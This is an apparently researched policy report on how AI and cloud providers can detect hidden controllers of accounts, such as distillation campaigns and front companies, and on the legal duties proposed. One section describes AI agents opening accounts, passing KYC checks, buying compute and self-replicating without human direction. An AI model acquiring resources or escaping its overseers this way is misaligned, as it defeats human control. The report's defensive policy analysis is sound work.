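A model provider has no delivery address to check, but it can monitor how an account is paid for, where it connects from and how it is used for as long as it stays open. A cloud provider can monitor much the same things. A hidden controller's name rarely appears in these records, so the provider must infer who controls the account from signs that often have an innocent explanation.

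### What a provider can see

| What the provider sees | What it can show about control | An innocent reason for a warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and company documents | Who formally owns or manages the customer | A clerk sent an out-of-date certificate |
| Corporate registers | Directors, shareholders or addresses in common with a known front | A formation agent gives hundreds of clients the same address |
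| Payments | Who funds the account | A parent company or lender pays the bill |
| Network data | Where the people using the account are | Staff travel or work remotely |
| Scale and pattern of use | Whether the use fits the business that the customer describes | A start-up is growing quickly |
| Links between accounts | Whether one party runs several accounts | Colleagues share an office connection and a company card |

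Documents and registers are most useful when they contradict each other or something else the provider knows. Cadence could have checked a map and discovered that its customer's address did not exist. Genuine documents can still fail to show who is in control, as in the Singapore example.

Payments are better evidence of control than network data, because a hidden controller usually bears the cost in the end. A payment from an unexpected company also gives the provider a name to ask about. Network data matter most when a rule depends on location. They are less useful for identifying who gives the instructions, since daily connections from Shanghai could come from a controller's engineers or from a software team the customer openly employs there.

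Providers can judge scale most easily for large customers. If a company with four employees rents 5,000 chips, somebody with much more money is behind the order, and the provider can ask who. It may be an ordinary venture capital fund. For API accounts, a provider can learn little from volume alone, as the alleged Alibaba campaign showed.

Links between accounts can reveal what no single account would. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such request is not suspicious on its own, but Anthropic became suspicious when variations targeting the same narrow ability arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

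### From a suspicious pattern to a name

A link between accounts shows that somebody is coordinating them, but the provider needs more evidence to say who. In the DeepSeek campaign, Anthropic noticed synchronised traffic and shared payment methods across accounts. It says it attributed all three campaigns it described in February 2026 "with high confidence". It used the request details and infrastructure already described, compared IP addresses, and in some cases had evidence from other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The other companies' evidence is especially valuable because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's records.

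Anthropic was confident about who ran these campaigns, but it could report only the ones it caught, and nobody knows how many it missed. It also caught them late, after MiniMax alone had made millions of exchanges. OpenAI's experience seems similar. It told Congress in February that DeepSeek was still extracting results with increasingly sophisticated tactics, despite OpenAI's greater efforts to prevent misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

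### What resellers and privacy terms hide

When a customer buys through a reseller, most of the signs in the table describe the reseller, because the provider sees the reseller's payment, company documents and servers. The provider can still examine the requests, but these are hard to interpret if the reseller mixes its clients' traffic, as Anthropic found one network doing. The provider may notice that some of the traffic looks like distillation but be unable to tell which client sent it.

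Privacy terms leave the provider with the account details but hide the requests. A contract may forbid the provider to keep or read a business customer's prompts. Technical designs can go further. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) proposes a service that keeps prompts and anything derived from them confidential by default, even from the provider. The provider would have to record each disclosure, and the user could inspect the record.

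A service that shows customers when the provider has read or disclosed their prompts would protect a hospital or a law firm from a provider that read them secretly. It would also complicate an investigation, because a suspect could see that investigators had obtained its prompts. The provider would depend more on payments, company records and links between accounts to detect hidden controllers, so it would have a reason to check customers of this service more carefully before they start.

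### What the US agencies advise

In their September 2026 advisory on distillation, the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that AI companies look for unusual prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. They suggest monitoring usage relative to subscription price, new accounts that go straight to maximum use, and volumes typical of a large business. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they also recommend comparing timing and behaviour across groups of accounts.

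The usage measures identify heavy users, whoever controls them. A programmer with a deadline may also use a full allowance on the first day. The measures would be little help to a cloud provider, because its customers rent large clusters to keep them busy.

The agencies also advise companies to alter their answers subtly for suspected distillers, which makes the answers less useful for training. SecureWorld explains that companies would do this without telling the customer, although the agencies want companies to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators of the changes. SecureWorld also warns that behavioural signs can both miss distillers and implicate honest customers, such as a large business whose usage resembles distillation. Such a mistake is harder to correct if the customer doesn't know about the change and so can't complain.

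### How many warnings would be right?

The number of honest customers harmed by such mistakes depends heavily on how rare fronts are. Suppose a provider runs the same check on its API accounts and on the companies that rent its large clusters. The rates below are invented because providers publish little about their real ones.

| | API accounts | Renters of large clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
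| Fronts (invented: 0.1% and 5%) | 1,000 | 100 |
| Fronts that the check flags (invented: 90%) | 900 | 90 |
| Honest customers that the check flags (invented: 1%) | 9,990 | 19 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8% | 83% |

The check is equally accurate for both groups, but a smaller share of its flags are correct among API accounts because there are 999 honest accounts for every front. Wrongly flagging even 1% of those honest accounts produces far more wrong flags than right ones. Catching 99% of the API fronts instead of 90% would raise the share of correct flags only to 9%. Wrongly flagging 0.1% of honest accounts instead of 1% would raise it to 47%.

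If the provider closed every flagged API account, it would cut off about 11 honest customers for each front. It would do better to respond with something honest customers can easily deal with, such as a question or a temporary limit. For the clusters, staff could investigate all 109 flagged companies by asking for contracts, calling their investors or visiting their offices.

The provider could also apply a stricter check to cluster renters. In the example, the check misses ten fronts, each of which might have enough chips to train a model. A stricter check that caught 99% of the fronts but wrongly flagged 5% of honest renters would produce 99 correct flags and 95 wrong ones. The provider could still investigate that many, though some honest customers would resent the questions and the delay.

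For API accounts, a second check would help if it used different evidence. Suppose it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first check's. It would again flag 810 of the 900 fronts but about 100 of the 9,990 honest accounts, so 89% of the accounts flagged twice would be fronts. In practice the mistakes are often related. A consultant who works abroad might fail a check on location and then a check on payments for the same reason.

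Judging groups of accounts may help even more. Suppose 200 accounts share a payment method. The check would flag about two of them if they belong to ordinary employees of one company, but about 180 if one front runs them all. The difference would be smaller if the employees had something unusual in common, such as an office in a country where the provider gets a lot of fraud. Even so, the provider would have much better evidence against the group than against any one account.

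Thorough identity and ownership checks therefore make sense mainly for services with few customers who can each do a lot, such as large clusters and the most capable models. For ordinary API accounts, the provider has to rely more on monitoring patterns across accounts. Even Didit's *The Hydra Account Problem*, a blog post from a company that sells identity checks, says that verification alone does not prevent distillation.

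### Sharing information between providers

Another provider's records are among the few sources of evidence that don't depend on what the first provider saw. They can also reveal activity that a customer has spread across several companies. In the earlier example, the operators of the five unconnected data centres could discover the restricted company's total capacity only by comparing customer records.

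OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already exchange information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that they and Microsoft founded in 2023, Hindustan Times reports. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the forum's members also include Amazon and Meta, but not SpaceXAI or any start-up. CNAS has suggested that companies share account details, network origins, patterns of behaviour and "hashed" prompts. A hash is a short code computed from a text, so two companies can compare hashes to find out whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other.

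The September advisory calls for sharing information across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators. SecureWorld points out that it doesn't specify who would organise the sharing or what legal protection the companies would have. Sharing could also cause an honest business to lose access to all of them, if one company wrongly labels it a front and the others act on the warning without checking.

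AI companies worry that working together against distillation could violate American antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had taken a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. According to Just Security, they had not discussed how to counter it.

Lawyers disagree about how much of an obstacle antitrust law is to providers warning each other about fraudulent accounts. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about agreements to slow the release of AI. Most who responded opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would help. Agreements to slow releases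 restrict competition much more than a warning about a fraudulent account does, so if the experts saw no need to exempt them, they would probably see even less need to exempt the warnings.

Just Security accepts that some sharing is presumably legal already, but argues that companies need certainty because an official opinion can take months and agency guidance would not stop private lawsuits. There is a precedent in cybersecurity, where the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission reassured companies in 2014 that they could share threat information, but enough doubt remained that Congress passed a law the next year.

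Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains that this law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, includes an antitrust exemption and takes precedence over other laws. Just Security argues that it doesn't cover the new AI risks. The protection is also fragile because the law has lapsed twice since autumn 2025, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), and the current extension ends on 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House's version of the annual defence bill would extend it through 2035.

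A bill before the U.S. Senate, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would create a similar antitrust exemption for AI. It covers the risk that China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or an entity "owned, controlled, or directed" by one of them, could distil or steal a model in a way that seriously threatens national security. The word "directed" could cover a front company with no foreign shareholders. Companies would have to prove that they shared information in good faith and only for security purposes, and recipients would need internal controls on other uses.

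The information-sharing part of the bill would let a provider warn its competitors about a suspected front, but it would not permit a boycott, so each provider would have to decide for itself whether to drop the customer. The bill separately protects agreements to limit the use of AI for security reasons if the companies notify the Justice Department first. Providers might use that part to cut off a customer together, though it seems to be intended for delayed releases.

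The Senate bill would remove the antitrust obstacle but not the one in communications privacy law. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids companies that offer communication or computing services to the public from disclosing the contents of customers' communications. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn (2026) argues that the Act covers AI companies and that prompts and answers count as "contents". She finds some support in a federal warrant to OpenAI that relied on the Act, but allows that the investigator may have copied standard wording.

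The Act is less strict about customer records, such as names and payment details, which a provider may give to anyone except a government body, according to the text published by FindLaw. Anthropic could therefore send a suspect's account details to OpenAI more freely than to the FBI. It would need an exception to send prompts to either.

One exception lets a provider disclose contents or records when necessary to protect its own "rights or property". It fits distillation reasonably well because the provider is the victim, but it fits a front company renting chips much less well, since that customer pays its bills and takes nothing from the provider. A cloud provider would need another ground, such as the customer's consent, to volunteer that company's records to BIS. Otherwise, it would have to wait for a legal demand.

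### When an AI agent directs the account

The controller of an account may not be a person or an organisation. An AI agent could in principle open an account, pay for it and decide how to use it without instructions from anyone. Most agents today work for an identifiable customer, so the ordinary checks apply to that customer. Those checks are harder to apply if the person who started the agent has died, lost interest or lost control of it.

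The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of some of the abilities an agent would need, including passing the KYC checks of financial services and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 tasks, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. These rates are averages, so they don't show how often a model passed an identity check.

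AISI also cautions that the tasks are simplified and that success on them does not guarantee success in the real world. The models did better at obtaining money and computing power than at copying themselves onto new machines and staying there. The results are more than a year old and probably understate what current agents can do, because models have improved a great deal since.

An ownership test would work badly on such an account because it is designed to identify an individual. Some legal scholars think a company could exist with no human members. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could form a limited liability company, bind it by agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw. Critics reply that under many state laws a company dissolves after a set period without members, often 90 days, and that courts might refuse to recognise the arrangement.

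Under the November 2026 rule, a provider would have no ultimate parent to trace for a company without members. A bank's check is harder to pass honestly, because the company must name an individual who manages it. An agent could get past that requirement only with a person willing to lend a name, and the paid Indonesian account holders show that such people can be cheap to find.

Most proposals try to connect each agent to somebody responsible. The identity company Sumsub sells a system that detects automated activity and, when the risk is high, requires a live person to confirm it, according to Help Net Security's *Sumsub's AI Agent Verification binds automation to verified human identity* (2026). This might suit a bank's website, where automation is unusual, but it would help a model provider less because programs send nearly all API requests. Proof that a live person is present also doesn't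 show that the person makes the decisions.

Others want agents to carry their own identification. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, has called for digital IDs for agents, but that the government has no unified system for identifying them across its agencies. NIST is working on standards for agents, according to Biometric Update's *Scramble is on to counter agentic AI gold rush with security transparency*. If an ID recorded who built and launched an agent, a provider would know whom to contact if the agent began to act on its own. If the operator never registered the agent, the provider would have to rely on payments, patterns of use and links between accounts.

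## What form should a legal duty take, and what would it cost?

Data centres abroad that want advanced American chips must now ask who controls their customers, but most other providers decide for themselves how thoroughly to check. Researchers, think tanks and companies disagree about whether the law should require more, and about who should bear the cost when a provider fails to detect a front.

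### Checks on the largest buyers

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose checking only customers who rent enough computing power to train a highly capable and potentially dangerous "frontier" model. The provider would collect proof of incorporation and the names of directors and beneficial owners, and would look into anyone the customer sublets to. It would report customers to the government only if they matched a "high-risk" profile. Warning signs could include unclear funding, a board with close ties to a country of concern, or large flows of data to that country.

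Egan and Heim would measure the total number of computations a customer runs, which depends on how long the customer rents the chips. The November 2026 rule measures the speed of the chips and leaves out rental time. Providers could calculate the total from their billing records, since they bill by the chip-hour, and would act on warnings when a customer reached 50% and 80% of the threshold.

The suggested starting point for Egan and Heim's scheme was the amount of computing used to train models like GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million to train. The Singapore company in the earlier example, spending $1 million a month, would take more than four years to reach that total. The scheme would therefore exempt almost every business, but it would also miss many front companies that rent enough chips to need a licence today.

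The threshold would also have to change over time. Egan and Heim expected the computing used for leading models to keep doubling every six to twelve months. A threshold that kept pace with that growth from October 2023 would have risen 8- to 64-fold in three years, and a new model like GPT-4 would now fall far below it. Raising the threshold this way makes sense if the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else, but not if it comes from what a model can do.

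A customer could evade any threshold by splitting a project. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, customers began breaking large transactions into smaller ones. Egan and Heim argue that splitting is unattractive to AI developers because they want large connected clusters. They also suggest that providers compare customer lists using a cryptographic method that reveals only the names the lists share.

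One answer to the privacy objection is that a provider can count chip-hours without looking at a customer's code or data. This protects trade secrets better than personal privacy, because the provider would still hold the home addresses, dates of birth and ID numbers of the customer's owners.

Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers, partly because a provider can see how much computing a customer uses and cut off access at any time, which is impossible once a chip has gone to China. They also expected a ban to push Chinese companies towards their own chips or other suppliers. BIS has since taken the stricter approach of requiring licences.

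### Cloud providers as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues would give cloud providers a larger role, in which they keep records, protect AI systems from theft, verify what customers are doing, and refuse service to those who break the rules. Their model is the airline industry, which checks passengers' identities and must sometimes deny boarding. Providers would also check American customers who train frontier models, which would close the gap in the 2024 proposal that a Chinese group could use through a Delaware company.

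*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) combines these checks with licences, so that only approved users could get the computing power needed for frontier training. Penalties would rise from fines to loss of access and criminal prosecution. The proposal presents this as extending the "success in finance" of customer checks, a claim that is hard to reconcile with the experiments on banks and company formation agents. A licence would still make things harder for a new front company, because it would need approval before it could get any chips.

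The objection to licensing is that officials would choose who may use AI. "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2026, when the US government was approving access to the newest models. He thought extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. ABP Live's *OpenAI's Newest GPT 5.6 Model Is Off Limits For Non-US Users* quotes OpenAI's argument that government approval keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems.

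Others worry about concentrated power. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) quotes John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free speech group, calling the government's moves a "power grab". The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) adds that limiting access may divert money from fixing the software weaknesses that make AI-enabled attacks dangerous.

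Supporters of checks can reply that a published rule for every customer is different from a list of customers that officials approve privately. Altman's complaint is a strong objection to the private list but a much weaker one to a duty to identify customers, which leaves the provider free to serve anyone the law does not bar. Coleman's worry about a few people controlling a powerful technology would also apply if three companies decided who gets access without the government.

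### A ban that follows ownership

Anthropic refuses to serve companies majority-owned from China, wherever they operate, and the law could require every provider to do the same. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) recommends a narrower version that depends on conduct as well as ownership. Under it, the president would declare an emergency over distillation and bar American companies from serving foreign companies that the government designated for taking part in it. If Chinese developers continued, the Treasury would block them completely, and its 50% rule would extend the block to their subsidiaries.

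CNAS prefers emergency powers because BIS does not currently treat API access to a model as something it controls. Putting a laboratory on the Entity List might therefore not stop a provider from answering its requests. CNAS also wants Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act and the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in April 2026. The second bill would require a public list of distillers.

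OpenAI argues against ownership rules on the grounds that nationality alone should not decide access. The June order shows the harm a pure nationality test can do. The order shut out foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders from partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

An ownership rule is less crude. A Chinese engineer at a Canadian company would keep access, while a Canadian engineer at a Chinese group's Toronto subsidiary would lose it. Anthropic defends its rule by arguing that Chinese law can compel the group to cooperate with intelligence services. The strength of this argument depends partly on how often the Chinese government uses that power over foreign subsidiaries, which outsiders can't easily measure. CNAS's version answers the objection better because it would not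 ban a Chinese company that had not copied anything.

### Action against resellers

Feldman, Dagher and Xiao argue that the US government already has the tools to go after the resellers who supply Chinese users. In a possible campaign described by CNAS, BIS would put resellers that take part in distillation on the Entity List, along with foreign aggregators that act as conduits and don't check their customers properly. The Justice Department would seek help from police abroad, and the Treasury would warn banks about payments to these businesses.

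Resellers can reappear under new names, so CNAS wants model providers to look more closely at any new reseller that shares staff, servers or payment channels with a listed one. This test is useful for detecting front companies in general because it does not depend on shareholder records. It would have helped Cadence, whose customer CSCC shared staff with the company that took over its Cadence software.

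The Atlantic Council reaches a similar conclusion from the trade in spyware. In 2013, dozens of countries agreed to control spyware exports under the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers arms and goods with military uses. Some countries never joined, others enforced the controls loosely, and sellers moved. For example, once export controls restricted the Israeli company QuaDream, it used a subsidiary outside Israel to reach European buyers.

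The think tank therefore recommends that all AI resellers and enterprise customers disclose their owners. It also recommends that the government track the officers and owners of restricted companies as they move to new ones, screen American investment in offensive AI, and bring in allies. The comparison with spyware sellers fits AI resellers better than the main American model developers. Spyware sellers moved to escape the rules, whereas these developers are staying put and their customers are hiding. Tracking individuals could punish an engineer who left a restricted company for an honest job, and a front company could avoid the check by hiring someone unknown.

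In *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, Uren (2026) is pessimistic about the whole effort, with good reason. CNAS found that one large reseller lists a "ban cost" among its ordinary business expenses, and Qian explains that when a provider closes a reseller's accounts, others can set up a replacement within hours.

Raising prices might be a more realistic aim than eliminating the market, although it would hurt students sooner than a wealthy laboratory. A smaller market could still expose laboratories, because they hide their requests among those of ordinary customers.

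Stricter identity checks also harm people who have nothing to do with distillation. Somebody without a passport or a national ID card cannot pass, while a reseller can pay somebody who has one. Cheng's interviews suggest that a dollar or so is enough in Indonesia. Qian warns that criminals could reuse the faces collected for such checks to open fraudulent financial accounts, and that the people who lent their faces would bear the consequences. A provider could limit the harm by asking for documents only when a customer wants risky capabilities or very large volumes. People without papers could then still use ordinary accounts, but so could a campaign that spread its requests across thousands of them.

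### Traceable accounts

*Beyond Training* (2026) describes a duty lighter than a full KYC check that would cover every API customer. Providers would verify each account holder's identity, keep logs that link requests to that identity, and give regulators access to the audit logs under documented procedures. Amazon's cloud business already identifies each customer and can log the customer's activity. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, but some customers can arrange for it to keep nothing.

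A front company would want that arrangement as much as a hospital or a law firm would. A legal duty would therefore have to specify who qualifies for the arrangement, and providers would need to check those customers more thoroughly.

Traceable accounts would also end anonymous use of the API. An employee who wants help understanding a document that suggests fraud by their employer may not want their name on any record. Short retention periods and court supervision would reduce the risk of misuse, but only collecting less information would remove it.

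*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes extending identification to AI agents. An agent taking economically significant actions would need a registration called an "A-corp", and businesses would have to check its credentials. A lighter version would apply only in fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. Registration would identify an agent that nobody had claimed. But a hidden controller could presumably register an agent through a front company, and the provider would still need to find out who was behind that company.

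### Leaving the choice to companies

Companies can change their rules much faster than governments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026), OpenAI scheduled screening of outside services that give users direct access to its models to begin on 20 November 2026. Anthropic clarified whom its regional restrictions cover in a policy that took effect eight days earlier. The Commerce Department has not finished its identification rule almost six years after an order required it to propose one.

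Whether companies will use this freedom well depends on what they stand to lose. CNAS points out that a model developer has a strong reason to stop distillation, because copying helps a competitor. A cloud provider that sells many developers' models has less reason, and the large American providers also offer models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. An aggregator earns more when it processes more requests.

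Voluntary checks are least likely to work when a front company rents chips and pays its bills, because nobody in the sale loses money. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found in 2026 that China depends on foreign cloud computing, and that gaps in policy and enforcement have kept the United States from fully using this dependence. This is a stronger argument for a legal duty on data centres than for one on model developers.

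### The design choices compared

| Proposal | Size threshold | Ownership or control test | Depth of look-through | Fault and safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Training on the scale of GPT-4 | 25% ownership, substantial control, or ties to a country of concern | Owners and sublessors | Penalties for deliberate failures; safe harbour not specified |
| Heim and colleagues | Frontier training | Verified identity | The customer and its activities | Not specified |
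| CNAS | Distillation "at scale" | Designation, then the Treasury's 50% rule | Resellers and their successors | Strict liability if the Treasury blocks a party; legal protection for sharing warnings |
| Atlantic Council | None | Beneficial ownership, plus key individuals | The full chain of resellers and enterprise customers | Not specified |
| *Beyond Training* | None; every API customer | None | The account holder | Not specified |
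| Company choice | Each company decides | Anthropic uses majority ownership; OpenAI relies more on place and conduct | Each company decides | The company bears its own losses |

The last column has the most gaps, although it largely determines how providers would behave. Suppose a provider earns $200 a year from each small customer in some country, and one customer in 1,000 is a front. If the government found every front and fined the provider $378,000 for each one, the fines would average $378 per customer. The provider would lose an average of $178 per account, so it would do better to close all 1,000.

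If the law excused a provider that made a proper check, and each check cost $39, as BIS estimated, the provider would make $161 on each account. It would keep serving the 999 honest customers, along with the front if the check missed it. The Treasury rarely fines a deceived company as heavily as this example assumes, so the real pressure to close accounts is weaker. Still, banks abandoned whole markets when small customers became expensive to check.

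A safe harbour could also protect providers that only complete the paperwork, as the experience of banks suggests. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that chip exporters file a form with BIS attesting that they verified a customer's beneficial owners and resolved any red flags. Accredited auditors could do the review. This would make it harder for an exporter to claim ignorance later, but a safe harbour should require more. A regulator could pose as a suspicious customer, as Findley and colleagues did with company formation agents, and protect only providers whose staff asked the right questions.

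Checking resellers' customers as well as the resellers themselves would cost far more. Suppose a provider has 50 resellers with 300 customers each. At BIS's rate, checking the resellers would cost $1,950, while checking all 15,000 customers would cost $585,000. Checking a random sample of 60 customers from each reseller would cost $117,000. If 5% of a reseller's customers were fronts, and checks always recognised them, that reseller's sample would have a 95% chance of catching at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

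Sampling customers would expose a reseller that tolerates fronts, but it would have only a 20% chance of picking a single laboratory hidden among 300 customers. The provider should therefore also ask about each reseller's biggest customers, since a laboratory needs a lot of a model's answers to copy it.

### What the duty would cost

The largest cost figures come from banking. Egan and Heim cite estimates that financial companies spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The 2024 federal budget allocated $229 million to FinCEN, including money for 350 staff, so U.S. companies' estimated costs were nearly 180 times the agency's budget. These totals show how expensive a broad system can become, but they cover far more than checks on owners and can't be used to estimate the cost of a cloud scheme.

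A scheme limited to frontier customers would cost much less than the much broader rule BIS proposed in 2024, which BIS estimated at up to $171.7 million a year. If a provider spent $50,000 investigating a customer before a $50 million training run, the check would add 0.1% to the price.

Fixed costs would burden small providers most. A compliance officer who costs $150,000 a year takes 7.5% of the revenue of a company that earns $2 million, but less than 0.01% of the revenue of one that earns $2 billion. Egan and Heim expect few small companies to be affected, because only large ones can host frontier training. That is true at their threshold but not at the November 2026 limit, which an operator can exceed with five racks of chips. Small operators could share an accredited auditor, but each would still have to act on what the auditor found.

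Governments would also have to pay for enforcement. US regulators did not enforce banks' reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reporting and to more evasion by customers. Egan and Heim recommend a dedicated unit in the Commerce Department, meaningful penalties and perhaps rewards for whistleblowers. Without such a unit, a new duty might mainly burden the companies that were already careful.

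Lost sales could cost far more than the checks. Anthropic estimated the cost of its ownership rule in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or cancelled soon after the November rule, about 73 times BIS's highest annual cost estimate for the 2024 proposal. Some of that business may return, and the rule was supposed to stop much of the rest.

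### Would customers go elsewhere?

The risk analysis company RANE (2026) warns that limits on American models could give Chinese rivals an advantage in selling competing models abroad. Customers can also download open-weight models and run them without an account. A strict identity check on ordinary API use would give some honest customers a reason to switch to one of these alternatives.

A business that needs a chatbot can switch to a somewhat weaker model, but the laboratories accused of distillation would find that less satisfactory because they want the answers of the strongest models. Universal checks could therefore drive away ordinary customers while the laboratories stay and look for another reseller.

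Rented chips are harder to replace, since the United States controls sales of the best ones in most countries. Egan and Heim would threaten to withhold chips only as a last resort to make foreign data centres adopt similar checks. They prefer to start with diplomacy, because customers who value privacy might otherwise move to countries with looser rules. Chinese chipmakers could eventually weaken the American threat by supplying the chips themselves.

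### Disagreements about facts and values

Governments could test several of these claims. They could use provider records to see how many honest customers leave when asked to verify their identity, and reseller prices to see whether enforcement makes access more expensive. Investigators could also trace whether subsidiaries of Chinese groups pass models or computing power back to their parent companies. This evidence would narrow the disagreement between OpenAI and Anthropic, though they might still choose different rules.

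Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same figures. In the earlier example of a check on API accounts, closing every flagged account would cut off 11 honest customers for each front. Somebody has to decide whether stopping the front justifies cutting them off, and the answer may reasonably differ between a translation tool and a model that can find software vulnerabilities. It is also a matter of judgement how much anonymous use matters and whether it is fair to refuse an employee because of who owns the company.

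The argument over who should choose the customers is partly about who would choose better, since officials and companies each have information the other lacks, such as officials' intelligence reports and companies' usage data. But Altman and Coleman would probably object to officials choosing customers even if the officials chose well.
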